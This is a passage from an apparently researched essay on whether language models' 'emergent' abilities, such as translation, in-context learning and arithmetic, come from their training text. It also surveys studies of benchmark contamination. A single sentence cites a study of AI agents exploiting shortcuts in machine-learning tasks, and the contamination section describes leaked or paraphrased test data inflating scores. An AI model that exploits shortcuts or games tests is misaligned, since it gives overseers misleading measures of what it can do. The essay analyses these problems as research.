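The other explanation is that a larger model needs fewer demonstrations because it can use weaker clues, such as shared words and a shared alphabet. The results for individual languages partly fit this explanation. When all detected non-English text was missing from the training data, the larger model's zero-shot score fell from 20.2 to 7.4 for translation from Russian and from 8.5 to 0.6 for translation from Arabic. The score did not fall for Portuguese (24.3 to 24.6), which shares an alphabet and many words with English. But a language classifier may also miss more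 text in familiar scripts, so more Portuguese may have remained in the data.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding a known number of translations to otherwise clean text and varying both that number and the size of the model. The existing ablations vary only the translations that filters can find. Briakou and colleagues also never ran the ablation on the 540-billion-parameter model itself. Extending the trend from models with one and eight billion parameters to one almost 70 times larger would be risky, and the trend could support either side. The effect of the translations might shrink to nothing, or the full model might learn from the few that remained.

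### The claim about Bengali

In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* showed PaLM answering questions in Bengali. The presenter, Scott Pelley, said that a Google program had adapted by itself to the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know", as quoted by The Daily Beast. James Manyika, a vice president at Google, said that after very little prompting in Bengali the program could "translate all of Bengali". *60 Minutes* called the behaviour "emergent properties" in a Twitter post that Futurism reproduced.

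Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that PaLM had trained on Bengali and argued that no system could speak a well-formed language it had never had access to. BuzzFeed News reported that, according to Google's own paper, Bengali made up 0.026% of the training data. If that is a share of tokens, it comes to about 200 million. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the claim that the model could translate "all of Bengali" and asked how anyone could even test that, AIwire (2023) reported.

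Google's spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but that nobody had trained it to translate or answer questions, and that it had picked up these "emergent capabilities on its own". This claim is much weaker than the one on television, and Mitchell's reply about the data does not refute it. Whether the claim is true depends on whether completing sentences that include translations counts as training in translation.

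At Google's annual conference in 2022, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". Briakou and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, later found 43,046 pairs of Bengali and English sentences in PaLM's training text, across 16,138 passages. Their tools make errors, so some of these pairs will not be real translations, but very likely others are.

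PaLM could translate Bengali into English zero-shot, scoring 30.8 BLEU in the tests by Briakou and colleagues, compared with 44.9 from French. The 43,046 pairs alone probably don't explain this, since a conventional system trained from scratch on so few would almost certainly do much worse. PaLM could also draw on more than 800,000 passages in Bengali alone, on what it had learned from translations between English and other languages, and on a vast amount of English. The eight-billion-parameter model trained on a sample with the same mix of English, foreign and bilingual text, but it averaged only 2.6 BLEU into English from Bengali and 28 other languages with relatively little text, while PaLM averaged 30.9. PaLM's much greater size and longer training account for most of that difference, but without an ablation of PaLM itself, we can't tell whether it could have translated Bengali without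 the Bengali pairs.

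## Learning from examples in the prompt

A model that can translate has learned one of the many things people do in text. In-context learning is more general, because examples in the prompt improve a base model's answers on many tasks, including some that probably never appeared in its training text.

Before GPT-3, researchers could produce this ability only by training for it. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) recount in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that earlier teams built training sequences in which the labels changed from one exercise to the next, so that a network could succeed only by using the examples given in that exercise. OpenAI did not train GPT-3 this way, which is a large part of why in-context learning became the leading example of an ability nobody trained for.

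### What GPT-3 showed

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with no examples, with one, and with as many as the prompt could hold. GPT-3 scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 on CoQA, where GPT-2 had scored 55. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, it got 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% right. With the most examples, it matched or beat every system that answered TriviaQA questions from memory, including systems trained on the task.

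GPT-3 got most of those scores without any examples, so they reflect what it knew more than how well it learned from the prompt. The team therefore added tasks that the training text was unlikely to contain, such as stripping stray symbols out of a word, or using an invented word in a sentence after seeing one definition. On the symbol task, accuracy rose with the number of examples, and it rose faster for larger models. Across 42 standard benchmarks, scores with a few examples in the prompt also grew faster with model size than scores with none. Even with examples, GPT-3 struggled with ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another.

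When a prompt consists of the lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". The prompt doesn't contain that fact, so GPT-3 must have learned it in pretraining. But "Marie Curie was" could also continue with "born", "a" or "awarded", and the two examples indicate which kind of continuation to give. In this case the examples select something the model already has. Brown and colleagues left open whether in-context learning is ever more than selection.

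### Inferring the kind of document

The prompt comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), who argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that selection is enough. Every document has hidden properties, such as its topic and format, that stay the same throughout. They call these its concept. A model that predicts text well has to infer the concept from the opening sentences, because it affects everything that follows. Given a prompt, the model does the same thing:

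p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose there are only two concepts, biographies and lists of people's nationalities. Before any examples, the model assigns lists a probability of 1%. In a list, the right nationality follows "was" 90% of the time, and in a biography 5% of the time, so each example is 18 times as likely in a list. After one example, the probability that the text is a list rises to 15%, and after two it reaches 77%. The probability of "Polish" is then 0.77 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 0.05, or about 70%. Without the examples it would be about 6%.

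Real prompts are stranger than this, since few documents jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model can still infer the right concept from enough examples, as long as each example adds more evidence than the odd jumps between examples remove. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence. The proof assumes that the model predicts its training text perfectly and that the prompt's concept is one of those that generated that text.

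To test the idea, the researchers generated 1,000 artificial documents, about ten million tokens in all, from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that steps through hidden states and emits a token at each step. Networks trained only to predict the next token in these documents became more accurate as the number of examples in the prompt rose from zero to 64. Examples didn't help when all the documents came from a single concept, because there was nothing to infer, or when the researchers made the transitions between tokens random. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts.

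That last result fits the training-data objection very well. On this account, a model recognizes tasks that were in its training text and can do no others. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the same Bayesian formula from toy collections to full-scale language models. But five concepts are very few, and later experiments with many more training tasks had a different outcome.

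### Text that repeats itself

Chan and colleagues at DeepMind looked for the property of ordinary data that makes a network use its context. Words come in bursts. A rare surname may be absent from a thousand pages and then appear ten times on one. Most words are also rare. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the xth most common word has a probability proportional to 1/x^α, with α near 1, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common.

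The researchers used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, because they could control every property of the training sequences. Each sequence had eight labeled images followed by a ninth whose label the network had to predict. In a "bursty" sequence, three of the eight examples showed the same character as the ninth image. Every character kept the same number as its label throughout training, so the network could either look the label up among the examples or memorize it. The test used characters absent from training and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random, so the network could succeed only by looking the label up.

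The networks did better on this test when more of the sequences were bursty. They also improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and each one became rarer. It also helped to give a character several possible labels but keep the same one throughout a sequence, much as a word can have several meanings but usually keeps one within a document. When all characters were equally common, the networks learned from context and memorized almost nothing. When a few characters dominated, they memorized the common ones and lost the ability to learn from context. At α = 1, about the value for natural language, they memorized the common characters and could still learn from context.

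In-context learning also tended to fade as training went on, even in networks that had acquired it early. Since the labels never changed, a network trained on the same characters often enough could label them from memory, without using the examples. This suggests that in-context learning competes with memorization, and that regularly including rare items in the training data helps preserve it. But these were small networks trained on images, so the result doesn't prove that language models lose the ability.

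The type of network mattered too. Chan and colleagues used transformers, the type behind GPT-3. Older recurrent networks of the same size never beat chance on the same data. Yet in Xie and colleagues' experiments, one type of recurrent network did better than the transformers, possibly because it resembles the process that generated the documents. These results don't support a general rule about architecture, but they show that what a network learns depends on more than the data.

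An objector can point out that Chan and colleagues' training sequences look a lot like the test. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), studies ordinary web pages, where lists of solved exercises are rare but looser parallels are common. In one example, a medical text mentions mortality rates "again in 2015" and later "infant mortality in 2013". The first phrase helps predict "2013" because it also has a year after "in".

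Chen and colleagues called such pairs parallel structures and found them automatically. They gave a small GPT-2 model one step of training on earlier phrases in a passage and measured how much this raised the probability of the last token of a later phrase. A large rise meant the phrases followed a similar pattern. The patterns included repeated phrases, punctuation, grammatical constructions, and facts such as a basketball player's name followed by his position. On average, the two phrases were 343 tokens apart.

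They then replaced the final token of each later phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the damaged text. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying a word, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, measured above chance.

| Tokens replaced at random | Fall in in-context accuracy |
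|---|---|
| Any tokens | 1.5% |
| Tokens that depend on distant text, but not through a parallel structure | 17.5% |
| Parallel structures, except exact repetitions | 37.9% |
| All parallel structures | 51.1% |

The models trained on text without parallel structures had lost the ability to pick up the tasks from the prompt, but they could still learn them through training. When Chen and colleagues trained them on 128 examples of each task instead of putting the examples in the prompt, they did as well as the models trained on text with random damage. Among the largest models, with 1.6 billion parameters, average accuracy was 62.4% for those trained without parallel structures and 62.1% for those trained on randomly damaged text.

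The method probably exaggerates the loss, though. Replacing "2013" with a random token removes an example of the pattern and also penalizes a model for predicting that the pattern will continue. Chen and colleagues chose this deliberately because their models were already pretrained and had to unlearn what they had picked up from such patterns. They could not afford to train from scratch, which would show whether in-context learning develops without parallel structures. The effect was also smaller in larger models. In-context accuracy fell by 52% in the model with 345 million parameters and by 38% in the one with 1.6 billion, which recalls the ablations of translations.

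### Induction heads

These experiments connect the ability to repetition in the data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic, describes a mechanism inside the network that uses this repetition. A transformer processes text in layers, each containing attention heads. For each token, a head computes a weight for every earlier token and brings over information from those with the highest weights.

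Suppose a story contains "Inspector Varga" and, two pages later, "Inspector" again, and each word is one token. Two attention heads in different layers together predict what comes next. The earlier head marks each token with the token before it, so "Varga" is marked as following "Inspector". At the second "Inspector", the later head gives "Varga" a high weight because of that mark and copies it, which raises its probability as the next token. Olsson and colleagues call the later head an induction head.

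Induction heads apply the rule that if A was followed by B earlier in the text, B will probably follow A again, whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues identify these heads by showing a model a random sequence of tokens twice. A table of common phrases would not help the model predict the second copy.

Next-token prediction would produce such a mechanism because copying reduces the loss on repeated text. If a model gives a rare surname a probability of one in 100,000, its loss on that name is 11.5 nats. If an induction head raises the probability to 50% when the name appears again, the loss falls to 0.7 nats. Names and phrases recur in almost every document, so copying helps more often than even perfect addition, which helps only where someone has written a sum. This may help explain why copying came so early in the models that Liu and colleagues followed.

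Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, a broader measure than success with solved examples. Early in training, this score improved abruptly while induction heads formed, and a small bump appeared in the loss curve. Single-layer models, which can't hold the two-step mechanism of an induction head, showed no such change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that induction heads could form at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Switching off the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning.

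They had only correlations for large models and called their case preliminary. Later work has extended the direct evidence a little. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off all the induction heads in three language models and gave them artificial sequences to continue. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

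*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses how training builds the mechanism in a simplified transformer. Changes along only three directions in the space of possible weights accounted for its appearance. The time it took to appear grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length required about four times as much training. At least in this simple setting, gradual training on a prediction task explains an ability that seems to appear suddenly.

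Literal copying can't produce "Polish", since the word isn't in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some heads match loosely, so that because "Marie Curie was" resembles "Albert Einstein was", what follows should resemble "German". They observed induction heads that also handled more abstract patterns, but it is unproven that this explains most few-shot tasks in large models. When Chen and colleagues left exact repetitions in the text and damaged only looser parallels, accuracy at copying still fell by 82%. Even copying from examples seems to draw on more than repeated phrases.

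### Problems absent from the training data

If in-context learning were only the recognition of tasks from pretraining, a model should fail at new ones. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using problems simple enough that they could calculate the best possible answer. Each problem had a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network received lists of eight random numbers, x, each followed by a number y, which was calculated by multiplying each number in x by the matching number in w, adding up the products, and adding some noise. The network had to predict the y for the next x from up to 15 earlier pairs. Every w in training came from a fixed set, whose size the researchers varied.

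There are two ways to solve the problem. One is to compare the examples with every w in the training set and average those that fit, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is its total squared error on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. This is the Bayesian answer and gives the lowest possible loss in training. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works out w from the examples without reference to any stored list. If w and x are single numbers, it estimates

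w = (sum of x × y) / (sum of x² + σ²).

Suppose the training set contained only w = −1 and w = 0.5, and a new problem has w = 2. The examples are x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4, so the right answer for x = 3 is 6. The first method puts almost all the weight on 0.5, which fits the examples better than −1, and predicts 1.5. Ridge regression estimates w as 10/5.25, or about 1.9, and predicts 5.7.

With up to about 64 training problems, the transformer behaved like the first method and did badly on new problems. As the number grew, it moved towards ridge regression much faster than the Bayesian answer did. The effect of more data on the same problems reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 problems. Below the threshold, the extra data pushed the transformer towards the stored list, while above it the transformer got better at problems it had never seen.

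This bears on the GPT-2 paper's argument that a perfect predictor of text would perform every task in the text. A perfect predictor here would use the stored list and fail on new problems. The network solved new problems because it did not reach the lowest possible training loss. It learned a general method that was slightly worse on the training problems and far better on the rest. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference on the training distribution can't fully explain in-context learning. The threshold also rose when the network had more layers and fell when the researchers increased a standard penalty on large weights. So the training data alone didn't determine which of the two methods the network learned.

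The problems in this experiment were new only in a narrow sense. Each was a linear regression in the same format, and the network, unlike GPT-3, was trained to solve such problems from examples. An objector can fairly call that training on the test task, but can't claim that the network was recognizing a problem it had already seen. The model in Xie and colleagues' experiment may have failed on new concepts simply because it had only five concepts to learn from. Nobody knows how many distinct tasks, in this sense, the web contains, though the variety of Chen and colleagues' parallel structures suggests a great many.

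### Whether other abilities are in-context learning in disguise

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) used in-context learning to argue against emergence. They reasoned that solved examples in a prompt work much like training on the task, so a good few-shot score doesn't show that the model already had the ability. To find out what it could do by itself, one has to remove the examples and also use a base model, because post-training on instructions might bring in-context learning back in another form.

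The researchers tested 20 models, with 60 million to 175 billion parameters, on 22 tasks. Earlier work had classed 14 of the tasks as emergent in GPT-3. The researchers counted an ability as emergent only if the largest model beat chance and its success couldn't be predicted from the smaller models' scores. To avoid putting base models at a disadvantage, they rewrote the prompts so that a model didn't need to follow instructions, accepted answers close in meaning to the right option, and checked 50 outputs per task by hand. When they used instruction-tuned models and included examples in the prompt, the same set-up reproduced the earlier findings of emergence.

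Without examples in the prompt, the base version of GPT-3 clearly met the criteria on only two tasks, one testing the grammar of nonsense words and the other testing facts about Hinduism. Two more qualified by less than five percentage points. Lu and colleagues conclude that the abilities called emergent come from in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language, and that these abilities give no reason to expect hidden dangerous ones such as planning.

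The paper's results leave room for disagreement. GPT-3 beat chance without examples on nine further tasks, which Lu and colleagues excluded because smaller models' scores had made this predictable. These tasks include Social IQA, a set of questions about why people behave as they do, and another set about strange stories. The researchers judged that none of the 50 questions they sampled from either could be answered from memory. The predictability of the scores is evidence against emergence in the sense of scale. It doesn't show that anyone trained GPT-3 to understand social situations, and in-context learning can't explain the scores, since there were no examples. The researchers also assumed that no test questions had leaked beyond those already reported, so these scores may be partly due to leakage.

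Lu and colleagues' account of chatbots is more speculative. They compared GPT-J, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters that was given five examples, with Flan-T5-large, a much smaller instruction-tuned model that was given none. On 16 of 21 tasks, either both models beat chance or neither did. The researchers infer that instruction tuning teaches a model to turn an instruction into something like a set of examples, which they call implicit in-context learning. But the two models would also agree if some tasks were easier than others, and the study did not look for the mechanism inside either model. It extended the conclusion to GPT-4 by argument, without testing that model.

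Even if in-context learning explains many untrained abilities, it is itself an ability nobody trained for. The explanation removes the mystery only if training also accounts for in-context learning.

### In what sense text trains it

Training on ordinary text largely does teach a model to learn from examples in its prompt, because using the context helps it predict almost every repeated name, phrase and format. Chan and colleagues' networks lost the ability when the data lacked this kind of repetition, and Chen and colleagues' models lost about half of it. The claim that nobody trained for the ability is true of what OpenAI's researchers intended, but misleading about what the loss rewarded. Chan and colleagues call the ability emergent in the same paper in which they trace it to the data.

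But in-context learning is an awkward case for objectors, because training on text teaches the model a procedure. If pretraining teaches a model a general ability to pick up patterns from its context, the model may perform tasks that no training document demonstrates, as the regression networks did with unseen problems. Objectors who explain in-context learning by the structure of text therefore can't assume that the text also contained every task a model does with it. Researchers can test this more strictly with models trained only on old documents, by putting examples of Python in the prompt, because they can be fairly sure that the language is new to those models.

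## Leaked tests and practice on the test task

Lu and colleagues had to assume that GPT-3's training text contained no unreported test questions. Researchers can look for such leaks in several ways, but each method misses some.

### Searching the training text

The usual method is to look for runs of words that appear in both the test and the training text. Radford and colleagues looked for runs of eight words (8-grams), ignoring capitals and punctuation. Across six standard test sets for text prediction, an average of 3.2% of the 8-grams also appeared in GPT-2's training text, while an average of 5.9% appeared in the test sets' own official training sets.

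The overlap made little difference to GPT-2's scores. About 15% of CoQA's news documents were in the training text, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those. Over the whole test, overlap added between 0.5 and 1 point to its score of 55. CoQA's questions and answers can't have leaked, because they came out after the researchers had finished collecting links. On LAMBADA, leaving out every passage with any overlap lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. Ten of the 273 pronoun puzzles shared an 8-gram with the training text, but only one appeared in a context that gave away the answer.

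Many matches in such a search are only common phrases. More seriously, the search misses rewordings. One problem in GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021, asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends two friends a 3-page letter twice a week. If someone changes James to Maria and the letters to reports, then reorders the sentence, the new version may share no run of eight words with the original, although the answer is still 624. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI agents exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, cites earlier work in which paraphrased test questions got past filters of this kind.

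Some researchers now also compare texts by meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test questions for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar content. Checking those roughly five million pairs is manageable, but doing the same for a whole pretraining collection would take far more work. Outsiders can't do it when a company keeps its training text private.

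### Asking the model

Researchers who lack the training text can still look for traces of it in what a model writes. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, looked for leaked test questions and for any other examples of the task, including the training examples that usually accompany a benchmark. They call the presence of any such examples in the training data "task contamination". In their view, a test is no longer zero-shot or few-shot if the model has trained on examples of the task, even if the prompt contains few or none.

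Researchers asked 12 models to write training examples for 16 classification tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions or spotting metaphors in headlines. The original GPT-3 had no instruction tuning and couldn't follow the request, so its failure to produce examples doesn't show whether it had seen any in training. Two later versions of GPT-3 produced examples for all nine datasets published before 2021.

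However, these versions also produced examples for two datasets from 2023, after the models' training text had been collected. Li and Flanigan suspect that the datasets' creators tested them on OpenAI's models before publication, as one team reported doing, and that OpenAI then trained on those queries. But a capable model might also make up an example from general information about the task, and the check can't rule this out because it didn't require the examples to match real ones.

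A stricter check is to search a model's output for exact copies of test answers. Spider is a dataset of questions with matching database queries. The models sometimes wrote a query exactly as it appears in Spider without being given the names of the database's tables and columns, which would be hard to do by guessing. Models that produced more exact copies also scored higher on the task, with a correlation of about 0.9, though Li and Flanigan could not tell how much of the accuracy came from the leak. This check works only when answers are long, since a model can correctly answer "yes" without having seen the test.

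### Datasets from before and after the cutoff

The main part of the study compared each model's scores on datasets published before its training text was collected with its scores on later ones. If leaked examples explain the scores, the model should do better on the older datasets. The 12 models and 16 datasets gave 192 combinations, 136 with an older dataset and 56 with a newer one.

Li and Flanigan compared each model's score with what a program would get by always giving the most common answer. For example, if 70% of the headlines in a dataset contain no metaphor, that program scores 70%. The models were far more likely to beat the program on the older datasets. For the newer datasets, Li and Flanigan set aside five combinations of model and dataset in which the model could write examples of the task. A model did significantly better than the program in only one of the remaining 51 combinations.

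To check whether newer datasets were harder, the researchers looked at the scores of models trained on each task. They found no relation between those scores and the dataset's date. They also found that one update of GPT-3 improved its results on datasets from before 2021 and worsened them on later ones, which is hard to explain as a general gain in ability.

The "one in 51" result for the newer datasets is weaker than it looks. Half of the 56 combinations involve four early models whose training text ended by 2020, and early models did poorly on many tasks. The difference between older and newer datasets remained when the researchers compared results within each model, although the most recent models could be tested on only a few newer datasets. The study also left out GSM8K and another task because they were known to be difficult for language models.

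Li and Flanigan could inspect some of the training data for Alpaca and Vicuna, versions of LLaMA trained further on small public sets of instructions (instruction tuning). They found 33 examples of one task in Vicuna's data, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA on that task. They found eight examples of another task in Alpaca's data, and Alpaca scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA on it. But the largest gain, 24.2 points, was Alpaca's on a task for which they found no examples. Either the search missed some or instruction tuning helps for other reasons.

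### Leaked examples that did not help

Finding examples of a task in the training data doesn't show that the model learned anything from them. King and Flanigan (2024), in *Unsupervised End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue with LLMs*, could investigate this because they used StarCoder, a code-writing model whose training text is public. They were building an assistant that books hotels and taxis, and claimed to do it without labelled examples. Labels in this field record what the customer has asked for at each turn of a conversation and what the reply does, such as asking about a price range.

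They searched StarCoder's training text for labelled turns and checked the results by hand. They found 42 turns for each of the two kinds of label, about six conversations' worth in total. The benchmark they used, MultiWOZ, has 71,522 labelled turns. Only 24 of the 84 turns came word for word from MultiWOZ, and half of the labels for replies were wrong. Some of the turns came from discussions of bugs in dialogue software.

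Retraining StarCoder without these turns would have cost too much, so King and Flanigan instead put the three most relevant ones in the prompt to see whether they would lead the model to reproduce anything it had memorized. The assistant's combined score, which reflects how often it helped the customer and how closely its wording matched a human's, fell from 35.0 to 33.1. Their finished system, further trained on labels it had worked out itself, scored 88.5.

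A fall of two points may be chance, and an example in a prompt may not have the same effect as one seen in training, so the experiment doesn't establish how the leaked turns affected the model during pretraining. But it makes it unlikely that a few dozen messy fragments account for much of the finished system's score.

### New questions in an old style

Comparing older and newer datasets also means comparing different tasks. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) avoided this by making a new version of GSM8K for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model, and the team matched them to the originals in number of steps and size of answers. When other people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected by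 chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set is probably no harder.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on them, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the models whose scores dropped could solve many problems they had never seen. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

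Zhang and colleagues then tested whether leaks explained the drops. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it saw in training, so they measured the probability each model gave to the old problems. Models that gave them a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop gave the old problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models gave them a high probability and their scores barely dropped, although their public training text contains a few of the problems.

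Leaks are therefore at most part of the explanation. The drops could also come from training on problems very similar to GSM8K's, or from developers choosing between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. A leak may also have little effect on a strong model. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data of that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

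New questions stop being new once someone trains a model on them. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private, but to test commercial models they had to send the problems to the companies that run them. Writing questions as templates and filling in new numbers each time produces endless questions but little variety. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) uses the idea of the one-time pad, a cipher key used once and then discarded. It reports results for dated editions of its test, ArxivRollBench2025a and ArxivRollBench2026a, with tasks such as putting text in order and filling gaps. A new edition can remove leaked questions, but a model that has practised these kinds of task keeps its advantage.

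### The same practice for every model

Researchers disagree about whether such practice is fair. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* treats heavy training on a test's task as a way to cheat on the evaluation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They reason that developers want models that answer questions well, so it makes sense to train them on questions, and that most people adapt a base model before using it anyway. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organizers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

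The researchers did much the same with 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They tested them on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and divided them into models trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to report adding instruction data to pretraining or choosing the training text by its effect on benchmark scores. To compare models of different sizes, the researchers fitted this formula:

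accuracy = r + a × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, 25% on MMLU. C is the computation used in pretraining, roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Accuracy doesn't improve with more computation until the point c, after which it rises at the rate a. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation.

That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before testing it on MMLU, or on about 600,000 maths problems before testing it on GSM8K. The advantage shrank to about half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models gained much more from the practice, which suggests that the newer ones had already had similar practice.

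As a check, the researchers deliberately created a gap by giving the practice to copies of the older models. The copies then scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. When both groups received further practice, the gap disappeared.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran a further experiment that separated practice from leaks. MMLU questions list four answers, and the model responds with a letter. The usual versions of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, don't list the options. Researchers instead use a cloze format, in which they check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The experiment used all three tests in both formats. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points, at equal computation. All the large gaps favour the newer models.

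| Test | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

If the newer models had memorized ARC's questions, they should have done better in both formats, but they did better only when they had to choose a letter. Most of their lead on MMLU therefore seems to come from being better at multiple-choice tests rather than from greater knowledge.

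Practice also changes how families of models compare. Before practice, Qwen 1.5 looked far better than Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored at chance. Pythia's training text is a curated collection that probably contains few test-like questions. After practice, scores rose with computation in much the same way in all three families.

The adjustment worked less well on some harder tests. On MMLU Pro, the newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, and on the hardest problems in a maths test called MATH, it fell from 1.6 to 1.3. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest the practice didn't resemble these tests closely enough. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, for instance, while most of the practice questions had four. The newer models may also be slightly better in ways that practice can't reproduce.

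### Emergence after practice

Many small models score at chance on MMLU, and scores begin to rise only above a certain size, so people have called this ability emergent with scale. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the older models to measure how practice changes the point where the rise begins. Without practice, scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations of pretraining, roughly the level of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice questions, they began to rise at 5.6 × 10^20 operations, about the level of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters.

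The jump on MMLU remained when the team used the Brier score, which takes into account the probability a model gives to each answer. All-or-nothing scoring, which some researchers have blamed for such jumps, therefore doesn't fully explain it. The jump became much smoother in the cloze format, even without practice. So a large part of the apparent emergence on MMLU came from models becoming able to handle the multiple-choice format. The smaller models probably had much of the knowledge already, since practice questions from other tests are unlikely to have taught them many of MMLU's facts.

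The GSM8K results are harder to interpret. Practice also made scores rise at smaller model sizes, but the 600,000 maths problems used for practice could have taught a small model mathematics it lacked.

The models still scored differently after practicing on the 64,000 questions. A straight line relating MMLU accuracy to the logarithm of pretraining computation then accounted for 95% of the variation between them, up from 63% before the practice. With the same preparation, a model's score still depended largely on what it had learned from predicting text.

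## Arithmetic

Arithmetic problems are easy to count, so researchers can compare how many a model solves with how many answers its training text could have contained. This comparison is harder for exam questions, because it is hard to say how many resemble a given one.

### GPT-3 and the lookup table

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random problems of each kind. The two-digit problems used numbers from 0 to 99, the three-digit problems numbers from 0 to 999, and so on. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right. The zero-shot figures are taken from a reprint in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

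| Digits | Addition, zero-shot | Addition, few-shot | Subtraction, zero-shot | Subtraction, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9 | 100.0 | 58.0 | 98.9 |
| 3 | 34.2 | 80.2 | 48.3 | 94.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 25.5 | 7.5 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 9.9 |

The search of the training text found 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems but only two of the 2,000 three-digit subtraction problems. Yet GPT-3 did better at subtraction. If it had been recalling answers, one would expect it to do better at addition.

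There are 900 × 900 = 810,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 100 to 999 (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, *Close enough?*, 2026), and judging by the search, the text contained the sums of only about 1% of them. Longer sums make a memorized table even less plausible. The five-digit test drew on ten billion pairs, and GPT-3 got 9.3% of its sample right. To match that rate, a table would need about 930 million sums, or half as many if order doesn't matter. At eight tokens per sum, which is probably too low, 930 million sums would fill 7.4 billion tokens, or 2.5% of the tokens GPT-3 was trained on, and people don't write out five-digit sums on that scale.

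This argument rules out a memorized table of answers, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 learned to add without being taught. The method children learn at school needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. The web contains those sums many times over, along with lessons on how to carry. Text can also teach a procedure without listing the results. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) describes a small model trained on a classroom method called GASING that got more than 80% right on problems outside its training examples. So failing to find a sum in the training data is evidence only against test leakage.

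### Common numbers

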